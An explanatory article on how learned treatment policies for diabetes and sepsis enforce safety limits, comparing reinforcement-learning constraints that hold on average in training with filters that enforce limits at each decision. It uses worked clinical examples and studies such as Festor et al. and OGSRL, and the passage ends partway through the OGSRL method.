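# Hard safety limits in learned treatment policies: constraints met on average in training and limits enforced at each decision

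## Learned treatment policies and the limits placed on them

A learned treatment policy is a rule, derived from data by a computer, that maps a patient's recorded state to a treatment or dose. Researchers have trained such policies for diabetes, sepsis and mechanical ventilation, among other uses, with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions whose effects may show only later. Clinicians must not follow some of the resulting recommendations. Suppose a policy recommends starting metformin, a common glucose-lowering drug, for an outpatient with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar is above target. His estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is 27 mL/min/1.73 m². Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labelling rules (2016), an eGFR below 30 is a contraindication to metformin, because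 poor kidney function raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can be fatal.

Developers have two ways to keep a learned policy from recommending that a patient with an eGFR below 30 start metformin. One is constrained reinforcement learning, which counts each such recommendation as a violation and trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping the expected number of violations below a threshold. This should yield a policy that seldom makes the recommendation. The other is to leave the policy unchanged and place a filter between it and the prescription. If the eGFR is below 30, the filter removes metformin from the options and passes on another one, whatever the policy recommended.

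For a rule as simple as withholding metformin below an eGFR of 30, the filter gives stronger assurance than a penalty in training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with examples from robots, vehicles and power grids, describe limits that enter only through the training objective as soft constraints, under which the policy usually becomes safer as training goes on but has no formal guarantee. A neural network's output also need not change sharply at an eGFR of 30, and may be almost the same for patients at 29 and 31. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards. If the predicted benefit of metformin exceeds the penalty, metformin still scores best.

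Training with soft constraints has the advantage of needing no explicit model of how the patient responds. A filter blocks only actions that break a written rule or that a model predicts will breach a limit. How much this difference matters depends on the kind of limit.

### State, action, reward and value

The *state*, written $s$, is the information about the patient that the policy receives when it makes a decision. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a diabetes system whose state at each clinic visit consists of 55 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results such as eGFR, past complications and the previous prescription. The state omits anything the clinician saw but nobody recorded.

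An *action*, $a$, is one of the treatments on offer. Nambiar and colleagues allow 13: maintain, increase or decrease the dosages of the current drugs, or start a drug from one of ten groups, such as the biguanides, which include metformin. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, use five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 25 combinations to choose from every four hours. Coarse options make some safety limits impossible to check. For example, "increase the dosages" doesn't specify a dose, so nobody can compare it with a daily maximum.

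The *reward*, $r$, is a number that scores what follows an action. In the diabetes system, a visit scores 1 if the patient's glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) is at or below 7% at the next visit, with 2 subtracted if severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) has occurred and 4 subtracted for complications or death. A patient who reaches the target but has one severe hypoglycaemic episode scores −1. Under these weights, which are judgements, two visits on target offset one such episode. The formula has no term for kidney function, so starting metformin at an eGFR of 27 lowers the reward only if harm is later recorded as a complication. In sepsis, the reward is zero at every step until the last, when it is positive for survival and negative for death.

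A *policy*, $\pi$, assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and most methods get there through the *action value*, or Q-value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; at $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.73. For the man in the clinic, $Q(s,\text{start metformin})$ is the total discounted reward the model predicts if his doctor starts metformin today and follows the policy at every later visit. The policy computes this total for each of the 13 options and recommends the option with the highest.

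Q-learning, the method behind many of these systems, finds the values through a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

The value of a treatment today equals the reward that follows it plus the discounted value of the best treatment in the next state, $s'$. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them, record by record, until the two sides of this equation roughly agree. Taking the maximum over treatments in the next state causes problems when the data are fixed.

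### Learning from records, and why rare treatments look too good

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes the result and revises its policy, many thousands of times. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this prohibitively dangerous in health care, because it would mean treating patients with a half-trained policy. Some groups let the policy practise on simulated patients instead, which is feasible in diabetes because physiologists have workable equations for glucose and insulin. For most conditions, the policy has to be learned from records of past care. *Offline* reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, the treatment given, the reward and the next state, without any new interaction. The clinicians' own pattern of decisions in those records is called the behaviour policy,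 $\pi_\beta$.

A policy that only copied the clinicians would gain little, so offline learning has to estimate how patients would have fared under treatments they did not receive. Suppose three treatments each have a true value of 0.5 for a certain kind of patient, and that 2,000 such patients in the records received the first, 1,500 the second and 4 the third. The estimates for the first two will be close to 0.5, but the estimate for the third could be almost anything. An estimate of 0.1 does little harm because the policy passes over the treatment, whereas an estimate of 0.9 leads the policy to recommend it to every patient of this kind. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate therefore selects for overestimates, which the Bellman equation then carries into the values of all the states that lead to this one.

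Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying problem extrapolation error. The network gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs that are missing from the data. A program that learns by trial tends to correct this error because it tries the overrated action and observes a poor result, but a program that learns from a fixed dataset cannot. Gottesman and colleagues describe how this can affect sepsis treatment. Doctors treat the sickest patients aggressively, and many of them still die. The records contain hardly any equally sick patients who went without treatment, so the data provide no evidence against a high value for withholding it. Policies trained in the standard way tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients.

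Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, counters the inflation with a penalty. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

over the recorded states. The last term is the usual one and pulls each Q-value towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In the bracket, $\mu$ is a distribution that favours whichever actions currently score highest, so the first expectation pushes high values down. The second, which enters with a minus sign, pushes up the values of treatments that clinicians actually chose. For a treatment that scores high and is also common in the records, the two pressures largely cancel. A treatment that scores high and is rare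 feels mainly the downward one, and its value sinks until only good evidence in the data could hold it up. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$ and with high probability, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The bound holds for the average over the actions the policy takes, not for every treatment separately, so the estimated values of treatments that clinicians often chose may still be too high. Nambiar and colleagues point out that when one option dominates the records, as "no change" does in many diabetes clinics, CQL may mostly recommend that option even when it is not the best.

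None of this teaches the policy the metformin rule, because CQL draws the policy towards what clinicians did, which can differ from what the label permits. Zhao makes the general point that algorithmic conservatism is "not a certificate of clinical safety". When the FDA revised the metformin label in 2016, it cited studies indicating that doctors often prescribed the drug outside the labelling of the time, to patients with mild to moderate kidney disease. If the training records contain enough prescriptions of a forbidden kind, the penalty treats them as ordinary practice.

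### Limits on the treatment and limits on the patient

The metformin rule is an *action limit*, a limit on what a clinician may give. A maximum dose is another. Action limits are convenient because everything needed to check them is available at the moment of decision. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, calls constraints *explicit* when they have a closed formula that a program can evaluate numerically. For the metformin rule, the formula is a single comparison of eGFR with 30. The treatments that pass all such comparisons form the patient's feasible set. A filter can compute this set at every visit without considering earlier or later ones, and the result will be correct as long as the eGFR on file is correct and recent.

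A *state limit* restricts what may happen to the patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the usual clinical bounds for blood glucose, where below 70 mg/dL counts as hypoglycaemia and above 180 mg/dL as hyperglycaemia. Looking at a dose on its own can't show whether it will keep a patient within these bounds, because insulin acts for hours. Suppose that a woman with type 1 diabetes has a glucose of 190 at two o'clock and takes a correction dose. An hour later the reading is still 185, so she takes another. Each dose is below the permitted maximum and looks reasonable given the current reading. By five o'clock both doses are acting and her glucose is 60. Clinicians call this insulin stacking, and a filter that checks only the size of each dose would have allowed both.

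Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, distinguish problems where only actions can be unsafe from those where states can be unsafe too. If only actions can be unsafe, an algorithm may treat the safety of each step separately. Once states can be unsafe, it has to look ahead, because an action that is harmless now may lead to an unsafe state several steps later. They define an action as unsafe if it has any chance, however small, of breaking the limit, and a state as unsafe if every available action has such a chance. For example, when a patient's glucose is 75 and falling, and a large dose of insulin is still active, withholding further insulin may come too late. Only carbohydrate would help, so a policy that can choose only insulin doses has no safe option left.

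Looking ahead requires a model of what follows each treatment. According to Krasowski and colleagues, verifying an action means computing a set that includes every state the action could lead to, checking that all states in the set are safe, and checking that from each of them some further action keeps the system safe. The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything relevant to safety, including its own uncertainty. An engineer can often supply such a model for a robot arm. But when a patient's insulin sensitivity is unmeasured and the patient may skip lunch, the set of possible outcomes is wide, and a filter that excluded every chance of hypoglycaemia would probably forbid most useful doses of insulin. In practice, filters for state limits therefore rely on a forecast that can be wrong.

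Many action limits stand in for limits on the patient's state. The metformin rule is meant to prevent lactic acidosis, and it uses an eGFR threshold as a checkable proxy for that risk. Even if a filter enforces the threshold perfectly, a patient given a permitted dose can still develop lactic acidosis.

### Judging a policy from other patients' records

Before a new policy is used on patients, its developers usually have to estimate how well it would do from records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation. One common method, *weighted importance sampling*, gives each recorded patient $i$ a weight $w_i=\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)/\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)$, which is the product, over all decisions, of the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment divided by the probability that clinicians would. The estimate is the weighted average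 $\sum_i w_iG_i/\sum_i w_i$, where $G_i$ is the patient's total reward. *Fitted Q evaluation* instead trains a separate Q-function for the finished policy, using the policy's own choice in place of the maximum in the Bellman equation, and averages the resulting values over the patients' first states. The main weakness is that clinicians treated few patients as the new policy would have. Gottesman and colleagues note that if the policy always picks a single treatment, only patients whose every recorded treatment matches its choices receive any weight. Suppose that clinicians and policy agree on 80% of decisions, independently each time, and that a stay in intensive care involves 20 decisions. The chance of a complete match is then $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, so only about 12 patients in a cohort of 1,000 would count towards the estimate. Researchers track this loss with the effective sample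 size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which falls towards 1 as a single patient comes to dominate the average. Fitted Q evaluation avoids the weights and gives steadier estimates, but it has to extrapolate for treatments that clinicians seldom gave, which exposes it to the same kind of error that makes rare treatments look too good in training.

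## What a constraint in expectation guarantees

Constrained training adds a second score, the *cost*, to the reward. In the simplest version, $c(s,a)$ is 1 if a decision breaks a limit and 0 if it does not, so starting metformin at an eGFR of 27 costs 1. The developer chooses a threshold $d$ and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

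This problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the constrained version as one of the most popular ways to write a safety limit, because the cost has the same form as the reward and the same methods can estimate both. The expectation averages over which patients arrive, how they respond and any randomness in the policy's choices. $J_c$ therefore describes a policy applied to a population, and a policy can satisfy the constraint while individual patients fare very differently.

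### The multiplier as a price

Most training methods handle the constraint by moving it into the objective. They define the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

and look for the policy whose lowest value of $L$, over all choices of the multiplier $\lambda$, is highest. If a policy breaks the constraint, the bracket is positive, and a larger and larger $\lambda$ pushes $L$ down without end. If the policy satisfies the constraint, the bracket is zero or negative, and the lowest value of $L$ is $J_r(\pi)$, which $\lambda=0$ gives. Maximising this lowest value therefore rules out every policy that breaks the constraint and ranks the rest by reward, which is the original problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, sets out this argument. Altman (1998), in *Constrained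 Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, a paper by one of the founders of the theory, showed that there is no duality gap for a broad class of these problems. In other words, searching for the right multiplier first and the policy second gives the same best value.

Since reward and cost are sums over the same steps, the Lagrangian becomes

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]+\lambda d$$

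For a fixed $\lambda$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$, so $\lambda$ is the price of one violation in units of reward. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the current estimate of the policy's cost and $\eta$ is a small step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the estimated cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

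Suppose an intensive care unit has two regimens. The aggressive one earns a total reward of 1.0 with 0.1 expected violations per stay, the cautious one earns 0.6 with none, and the threshold is 0.02. Training subtracts a penalty for each expected violation and adjusts its size. When the penalty is zero, the aggressive regimen scores higher, but its expected violations exceed the threshold, so the penalty rises. At a penalty of 4 the two regimens tie, since $1.0-4\times0.1=0.6$. Above 4 the cautious regimen scores higher, and the penalty falls because the expected violations are now below the threshold. The best solution gives the aggressive regimen to a random 20% of patients, which meets the threshold exactly ($0.2\times0.1=0.02$) and earns an average reward of 0.68.

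The penalty weight alone does not determine the 20% figure, because at a weight of 4 every mixture of the two regimens scores the same. Szepesvári makes this point in general and adds that randomised decisions are hard to defend when someone asks who is accountable. In this example, a hospital that refused to choose treatments at random would have to give everyone the cautious regimen and accept 0.6. In larger problems, finding the best policy without randomisation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an efficient algorithm for finding a non-random policy close to the best one.

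### What a 2% average permits

Suppose a policy makes 20 decisions for each of 1,000 patients, and the constraint allows at most 2% of all decisions to violate a rule. If 950 patients have no violations and the other 50 have 8 each (40% of their decisions), there are 400 violations in 20,000 decisions. That is exactly 2%, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

Training applies the same penalty, $\lambda$, to a violation in any patient, so the policy breaks the limit wherever it predicts that doing so will raise the reward by more than $\lambda$. If those gains are concentrated in one kind of patient, such as people with failing kidneys, the violations will be too. Zhao notes that constraints in expectation may not be enough in clinical use when a rare violation is severe.

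The arithmetic behind this is easiest to see in McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The method there gives the policy a budget $b$ of expected future cost and, at each decision, makes it assign a budget $b_{s'}$ to every state that could come next, subject to

$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b$$

A constraint in expectation can allow a policy to concentrate all its violations on the sickest patients. If the limit is 2% of decisions, a stay of 20 decisions may contain 0.4 violations on average. Suppose the first decision breaks no rule, and each patient then has a 5% chance of deteriorating. The policy can commit 8 violations for each patient who deteriorates and none for the others and still meet the limit, because $0.05\times8+0.95\times0=0.4$.

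The guarantee also applies only at the start of the stay. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that low costs early on can offset high costs later. They propose a stricter condition, under which the expected cost from now on must stay within a bound after every history possible under the policy. With a bound of 0.4, the policy could no longer lead to an expected 8 violations for a patient once her record showed that she had deteriorated. Such a policy may need to take into account how the patient reached her present state. In their small example, a process reaches the same state from two starting points, and only one of them allows any further cost. A policy that uses only the current state must treat both cases alike and earns no reward, whereas one with memory of the starting point can earn a reward in the permitted case. They prove that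 finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding policies with memory when each bound may be exceeded by a small chosen amount.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a problem with constraints on expected frequencies can have a single optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the process has reached. A doctor who solved the problem again halfway through a patient's stay, with the same limit, might therefore get a different plan from the one she was following.

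The average does bound something. If $N$ is the number of violations in a stay, Markov's inequality states that

$$P(N\ge k)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{k}$$

since a share $p$ of patients with at least $k$ violations each would by itself bring the average to $pk$. An expected 0.1 violations per stay therefore means at most a 10% chance of any violation. In the 2% example the expected number is 0.4, so at most 40% of patients have a violation and at most 5% have eight or more. The second bound is exact here, which makes the example the worst case that the average allows. To guarantee that at most one patient in 1,000 has any violation by this route, a developer would need an average of 0.001 per stay and an estimate precise enough to confirm it.

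Discounting weakens the bound. At $\gamma=0.9$, a violation at the twentieth decision counts as $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14. A discounted cost of 0.1 therefore allows up to a 74% chance of a violation somewhere in the stay, if the violations come at the end. A late overdose matters to a patient as much as an early one, so a developer who wants to use Markov's inequality should count violations without a discount.

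### A threshold of zero

In theory, a constraint in expectation becomes a hard limit if its threshold $d$ is set to zero and costs cannot be negative. A non-negative quantity whose average is zero must be zero with probability one, because any positive probability of a positive value would raise the average above zero. This also holds with discounting, since every step still has a positive weight.

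The argument fails if costs can be negative. Suppose a developer defines the cost as the dose minus the maximum dose. A dose two units over the maximum for one patient is then cancelled by a dose two units under it for another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2024) gives the example of a cost that alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 rounds, so that the total is zero although half of the rounds break the limit. The developer can avoid this by counting only the excess, $\max(0,\text{dose}-\text{maximum})$, or by using the yes-or-no cost.

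Even with a well-defined cost, training usually falls short of zero, partly because of how the price behaves. The theory behind the price relies on *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the condition mild in practice because developers usually know of such a policy. At a threshold of zero there cannot be one, since no policy has fewer than zero violations. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) shows what the spare room is for:

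$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\text{margin of }\bar\pi}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best permitted policy and $\bar\pi$ is one that satisfies the constraint with a margin. In the two-regimen example, the bound is $(0.68-0.60)/0.02=4$, which is the correct multiplier. When the threshold falls to zero, the margin does too, and there is no longer a finite bound. Any multiplier of 4 or more then works equally well in theory.

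During training, the update rule can then never lower the penalty weight, because the estimated cost is never below zero. Many neural-network policies also give every option a nonzero probability, so the true cost never reaches zero and the weight may keep growing throughout training. A very high weight distorts the choice among permitted treatments. At a weight of 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the estimated cost of a harmless treatment changes its score by 1, more than twice the difference in reward between the two regimens. Developers can cap the weight, but it then acts as a fixed penalty, which a large enough predicted benefit outweighs.

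Developers also cannot observe the expected cost directly. If they watch 1,000 stays under a policy and see no violations, the true share of stays with a violation could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Records of patients treated by doctors provide much less evidence. If the policy's choices match the recorded treatment throughout in only 12 stays, and none of those has a violation, the true share could be as high as 22%. Function approximation adds further errors. The extrapolation error that inflates the estimated values of rare treatments can also lower their estimated costs, so a forbidden treatment that clinicians seldom gave may look permitted.

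Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, presented an algorithm that learns from fixed records and, with high probability, achieves what they call zero constraint violation. This means that the policy's expected total satisfies the constraint exactly, though individual violations can still occur. The algorithm aims for a slightly stricter threshold than the real one to leave room for estimation errors. This requires a margin, and the number of records in their guarantee grows with the inverse square of the margin, so half the margin requires four times the records. They also proved that the margin is necessary. Without it, for any algorithm there are problems on which the expected excess over the threshold shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ records. A threshold of zero violations leaves no margin because no stricter target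 exists.

### Other ways to write the limit

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the plain average, and the 1,000 patients show how they differ.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad event, for example $P(N\ge1)\le\delta$. In the example, 5% of patients have at least one violation, so the policy passes at $\delta=5\%$ and fails at 1%. The constraint doesn't account for severity, so the result would be the same if each of the 50 patients had one violation instead of eight.

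*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst-off share of patients. At the 95% level,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}(N)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,N-\nu)]}{0.05}\Big\}$$

which in the example is 8 violations per stay, twenty times the overall average. The answer depends on how large a tail the developer chooses. The worst 10% consist of the 50 affected patients and 50 others with no violations, so their average is only 4. If the harmed group is much smaller than the tail, CVaR dilutes it just as the overall average does.

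An *almost-sure constraint* must hold with probability one. Applied to a total, it still allows violations up to the budget, so the policy in the example would satisfy a limit of 8 per stay. A *per-step constraint* applies to every decision separately, but Wachi and colleagues list one version that limits only the expected cost at each step. If the violations are spread evenly over the stay, each decision has a 2% violation rate and the policy satisfies this version too. A constraint that is both per-step and almost-sure, with a threshold of zero on the yes-or-no cost, is a hard limit, because no decision may break it. In theory, a threshold of zero on the total is equivalent, whether the constraint is almost-sure or in expectation.

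| Constraint | Limit | In the example | Does the policy pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Average of 0.4 violations per stay | 0.4 | Yes |
| Chance | 1% of patients with any violation | 5% | No |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Average of 0.4 violations per stay in that group | 8 | No |
| Almost-sure, on the total | 8 violations in any stay | 8 at most | Yes |
| Per-step, in expectation | 2% of patients at each decision | 2% if evenly spread | Yes |
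| Per-step, almost-sure | No violation at any decision | 400 violations | No |

Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on a total can be converted into a per-step limit by adding the remaining budget to the state. For example, if the limit is 4 g of paracetamol a day, a patient who has had three 1 g doses that day has 1 g left, so the check is whether the next dose is at most 1 g. The same conversion works for any limit on a cumulative dose, as long as the record of earlier doses is complete.

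Constraints on the plain average remain common partly because they are easier to compute with. If the policy may randomise, standard linear programming efficiently finds the best policy under an expectation constraint. According to McMahan, the problem is NP-hard for the other kinds of constraint, even with randomisation. The method of assigning budgets avoids this difficulty by rounding. In polynomial time, it finds a policy whose reward is at least the best possible within the budget, although the policy may exceed the budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The method handles expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints. For an almost-sure constraint, the weighted sum over next states becomes a maximum, so the budget of every state that could follow has to fit, and the policy can no longer assign 8 violations to an unlucky 5%. If the cost is a count of violations, an excess below 1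 makes no difference to an almost-sure limit, because violations are whole numbers. In a chance constraint, though, $\varepsilon$ also adds to the permitted probability. The method assumes that the developer knows the probability of each next state, which nobody knows for patients.

Wachi and colleagues say that almost-sure constraints, which are stricter than constraints in expectation, tend to give safer policies with lower reward. Of the six offline methods in their table of representative work, five limit the expected total cost and the sixth is listed under the expected cost at each step. A developer training a policy on patient records will therefore mostly find methods that limit cost on average.

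### Safety at every decision while learning

Shi and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns by trial without ever breaking a per-step limit, even when states as well as actions can be unsafe. For each step, it estimates the quantity being limited, adds a margin for uncertainty, and treats the step as safe only if the sum is under the limit. It then works backwards from the end of the episode, keeping only the actions whose possible next states are all already in the safe set. As experience accumulates, the margins shrink and more actions become available. The total reward it loses relative to the best safe policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends towards zero.

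The result depends on strong assumptions. The program must start with one complete course of action known to be safe, since otherwise it could not get through the first episode. In medicine this might be an established protocol, if it never leads to an unsafe state. The program also needs a list of the states that can follow each action, though not their probabilities. If the list omits an unsafe state that can occur, a patient may end up in it, and if it includes one that cannot occur, the program may never try the best treatment. The probabilities and the safety values must also be linear functions of features chosen in advance.

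Wei and colleagues dropped the requirement of a known safe course and assumed only that every state has some safe action, which the program has to find. Violations are then unavoidable. They count only the excess over the limit, so that safe decisions cannot offset unsafe ones, and prove that the total excess can be limited to growing roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on that rate. If the number of patients grew from 100 to 10,000, the total excess would rise about tenfold and the average per patient would fall to about a tenth. The algorithm tries risky actions early to learn which ones to avoid, so its first patients would bear most of the harm.

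Wei and colleagues also use a penalty that grows with every violation, never falls, and has a minimum that rises with each episode. The usual penalty falls whenever the policy is under the limit, so a run of safe decisions reduces the penalty for the next violation.

These difficulties arise because the program has to learn what is unsafe. Gan and Mandal observe that a constraint on every step can often be read as a set of safe actions for each state. For an action limit such as the metformin rule, that set is the feasible set. The developer already knows it, and a program can enforce it without estimating probabilities.

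## Training a policy to respect limits

A policy that avoids unsafe decisions on its own needs less correction from a filter. To train such a policy, researchers have tried methods ranging from subtracting points for violations to imposing a condition on every step.

### A fixed penalty

The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Its reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined how often it recommended plainly dangerous doses and whether a penalty would make it do so less often. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, two of too little treatment and two of too much, and looked for them in 984,269 recorded decisions from MIMIC-III, a public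 database of intensive care stays. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure, and CVP is central venous pressure, which is low when the circulation may need more fluid.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Treatment | Decisions in that condition | Clinicians' share of hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
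| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Untreated lack of fluid | MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Too much fluid | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, more than 10 L of fluid already retained | More than 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward of every recorded decision that matched a hazard, and retrained the policy. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy's behaviour.

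Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, 2.2% of the total. In the same situations, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 hazardous recommendations, and the version retrained with the penalty made 18,929. Festor and colleagues report this as a 12% reduction compared with clinicians, but more than half of that reduction was already present in the original policy. Adding the penalty removed 1,150 hazardous recommendations, about 6% of the original policy's total.

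The effect may be small partly because the AI Clinician sorts patients into a fixed number of groups and recommends one treatment for each. Suppose that 5% of the patients in a group have a MAP below 55. Withholding treatment from the whole group then carries an average penalty of $0.05\times30=1.5$ points, which a modest predicted benefit for the other 95% can outweigh. A larger penalty would favor treating the group, but that would include patients who don't need treatment. The retrained policy did recommend low-dose vasopressors more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure.

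The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for the clinicians. We can infer little about survival from this drop, because only the retrained policy's score includes the penalties. Some of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate, for example in patients near the end of life, and the blood pressure thresholds are disputable.

Later work adjusted the penalty during training to meet a stated budget, instead of setting it by hand. It also began to limit the conditions patients reach, not just the treatments they receive.

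### A budget for guideline violations

Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, trained sepsis policies on MIMIC-III with and without a Lagrangian cost term. Their base method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), is offline and estimates the value of the best recorded treatments without evaluating treatments that clinicians never gave. Each policy chooses among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours, for up to 72 hours, and the reward is 1 if the patient survives and −1 if not.

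The constraint allows, on average, at most 10% of decisions to break a rule derived from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international treatment guideline. A decision breaks a rule if, for example, it gives high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid or continues aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. Liang and colleagues ran the experiment with two versions of the patient's state. One used only structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the other added clinical notes and the pattern of what staff measured and when.

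| Policy | Decisions that break a rule | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| IQL, structured data | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| IQL, full data | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Constrained IQL, structured data | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Constrained IQL, full data | 5.3% | 0.662 |

Without the constraint, the policy trained on structured data broke the rules more than twice as often as clinicians did. Maximising estimated survival moved it away from the guideline, and it is impossible to tell from the records alone whether those departures would help patients or the estimates are too high. The constraint cut violations by more than half in both versions and lowered the estimated value by less than 3%.

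Both constrained policies finished below the 10% budget. In theory, a policy that gains reward by breaking rules should use its whole budget, so training produced policies more cautious than the exact solution. With the same budget, the policy with more complete information about the patient broke fewer rules. Liang and colleagues conclude that better patient information and explicit constraints complement each other.

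Even so, violations remained at a rate of 5.3% per decision. A patient who stays for the full 72 hours goes through 18 decisions, so the expected number of violations is about 0.95. By Markov's inequality, up to 95% of such patients could have at least one. These rules are action limits, so a filter could have removed every remaining violation, provided each state had at least one permitted action.

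### Keeping patients within the range of the records

Conservative Q-learning discourages treatments that are rare in the records. A series of common treatments can still bring a patient into a condition that is rare in the records, where predictions about the next treatment are unreliable. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore limit the states a policy may reach. They point out that many sepsis studies reward a low SOFA score, which adds up the dysfunction of several organs, and that a policy can do well on this score while the patient passes through unsafe states.

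Their method, OGSRL, first uses the records to fit a model of how a patient changes over four hours under a given treatment. It then fits a *guardian*, a classifier that marks combinations of state and treatment as inside or outside the range of the records. Finally, it searches for a policy that does well in the model while meeting two kinds of budget:

$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\hat g}^\pi\le \bar c_{\hat g},\qquad V_{c_j}^\pi\le\bar c_j \;\text{ for each } j$$

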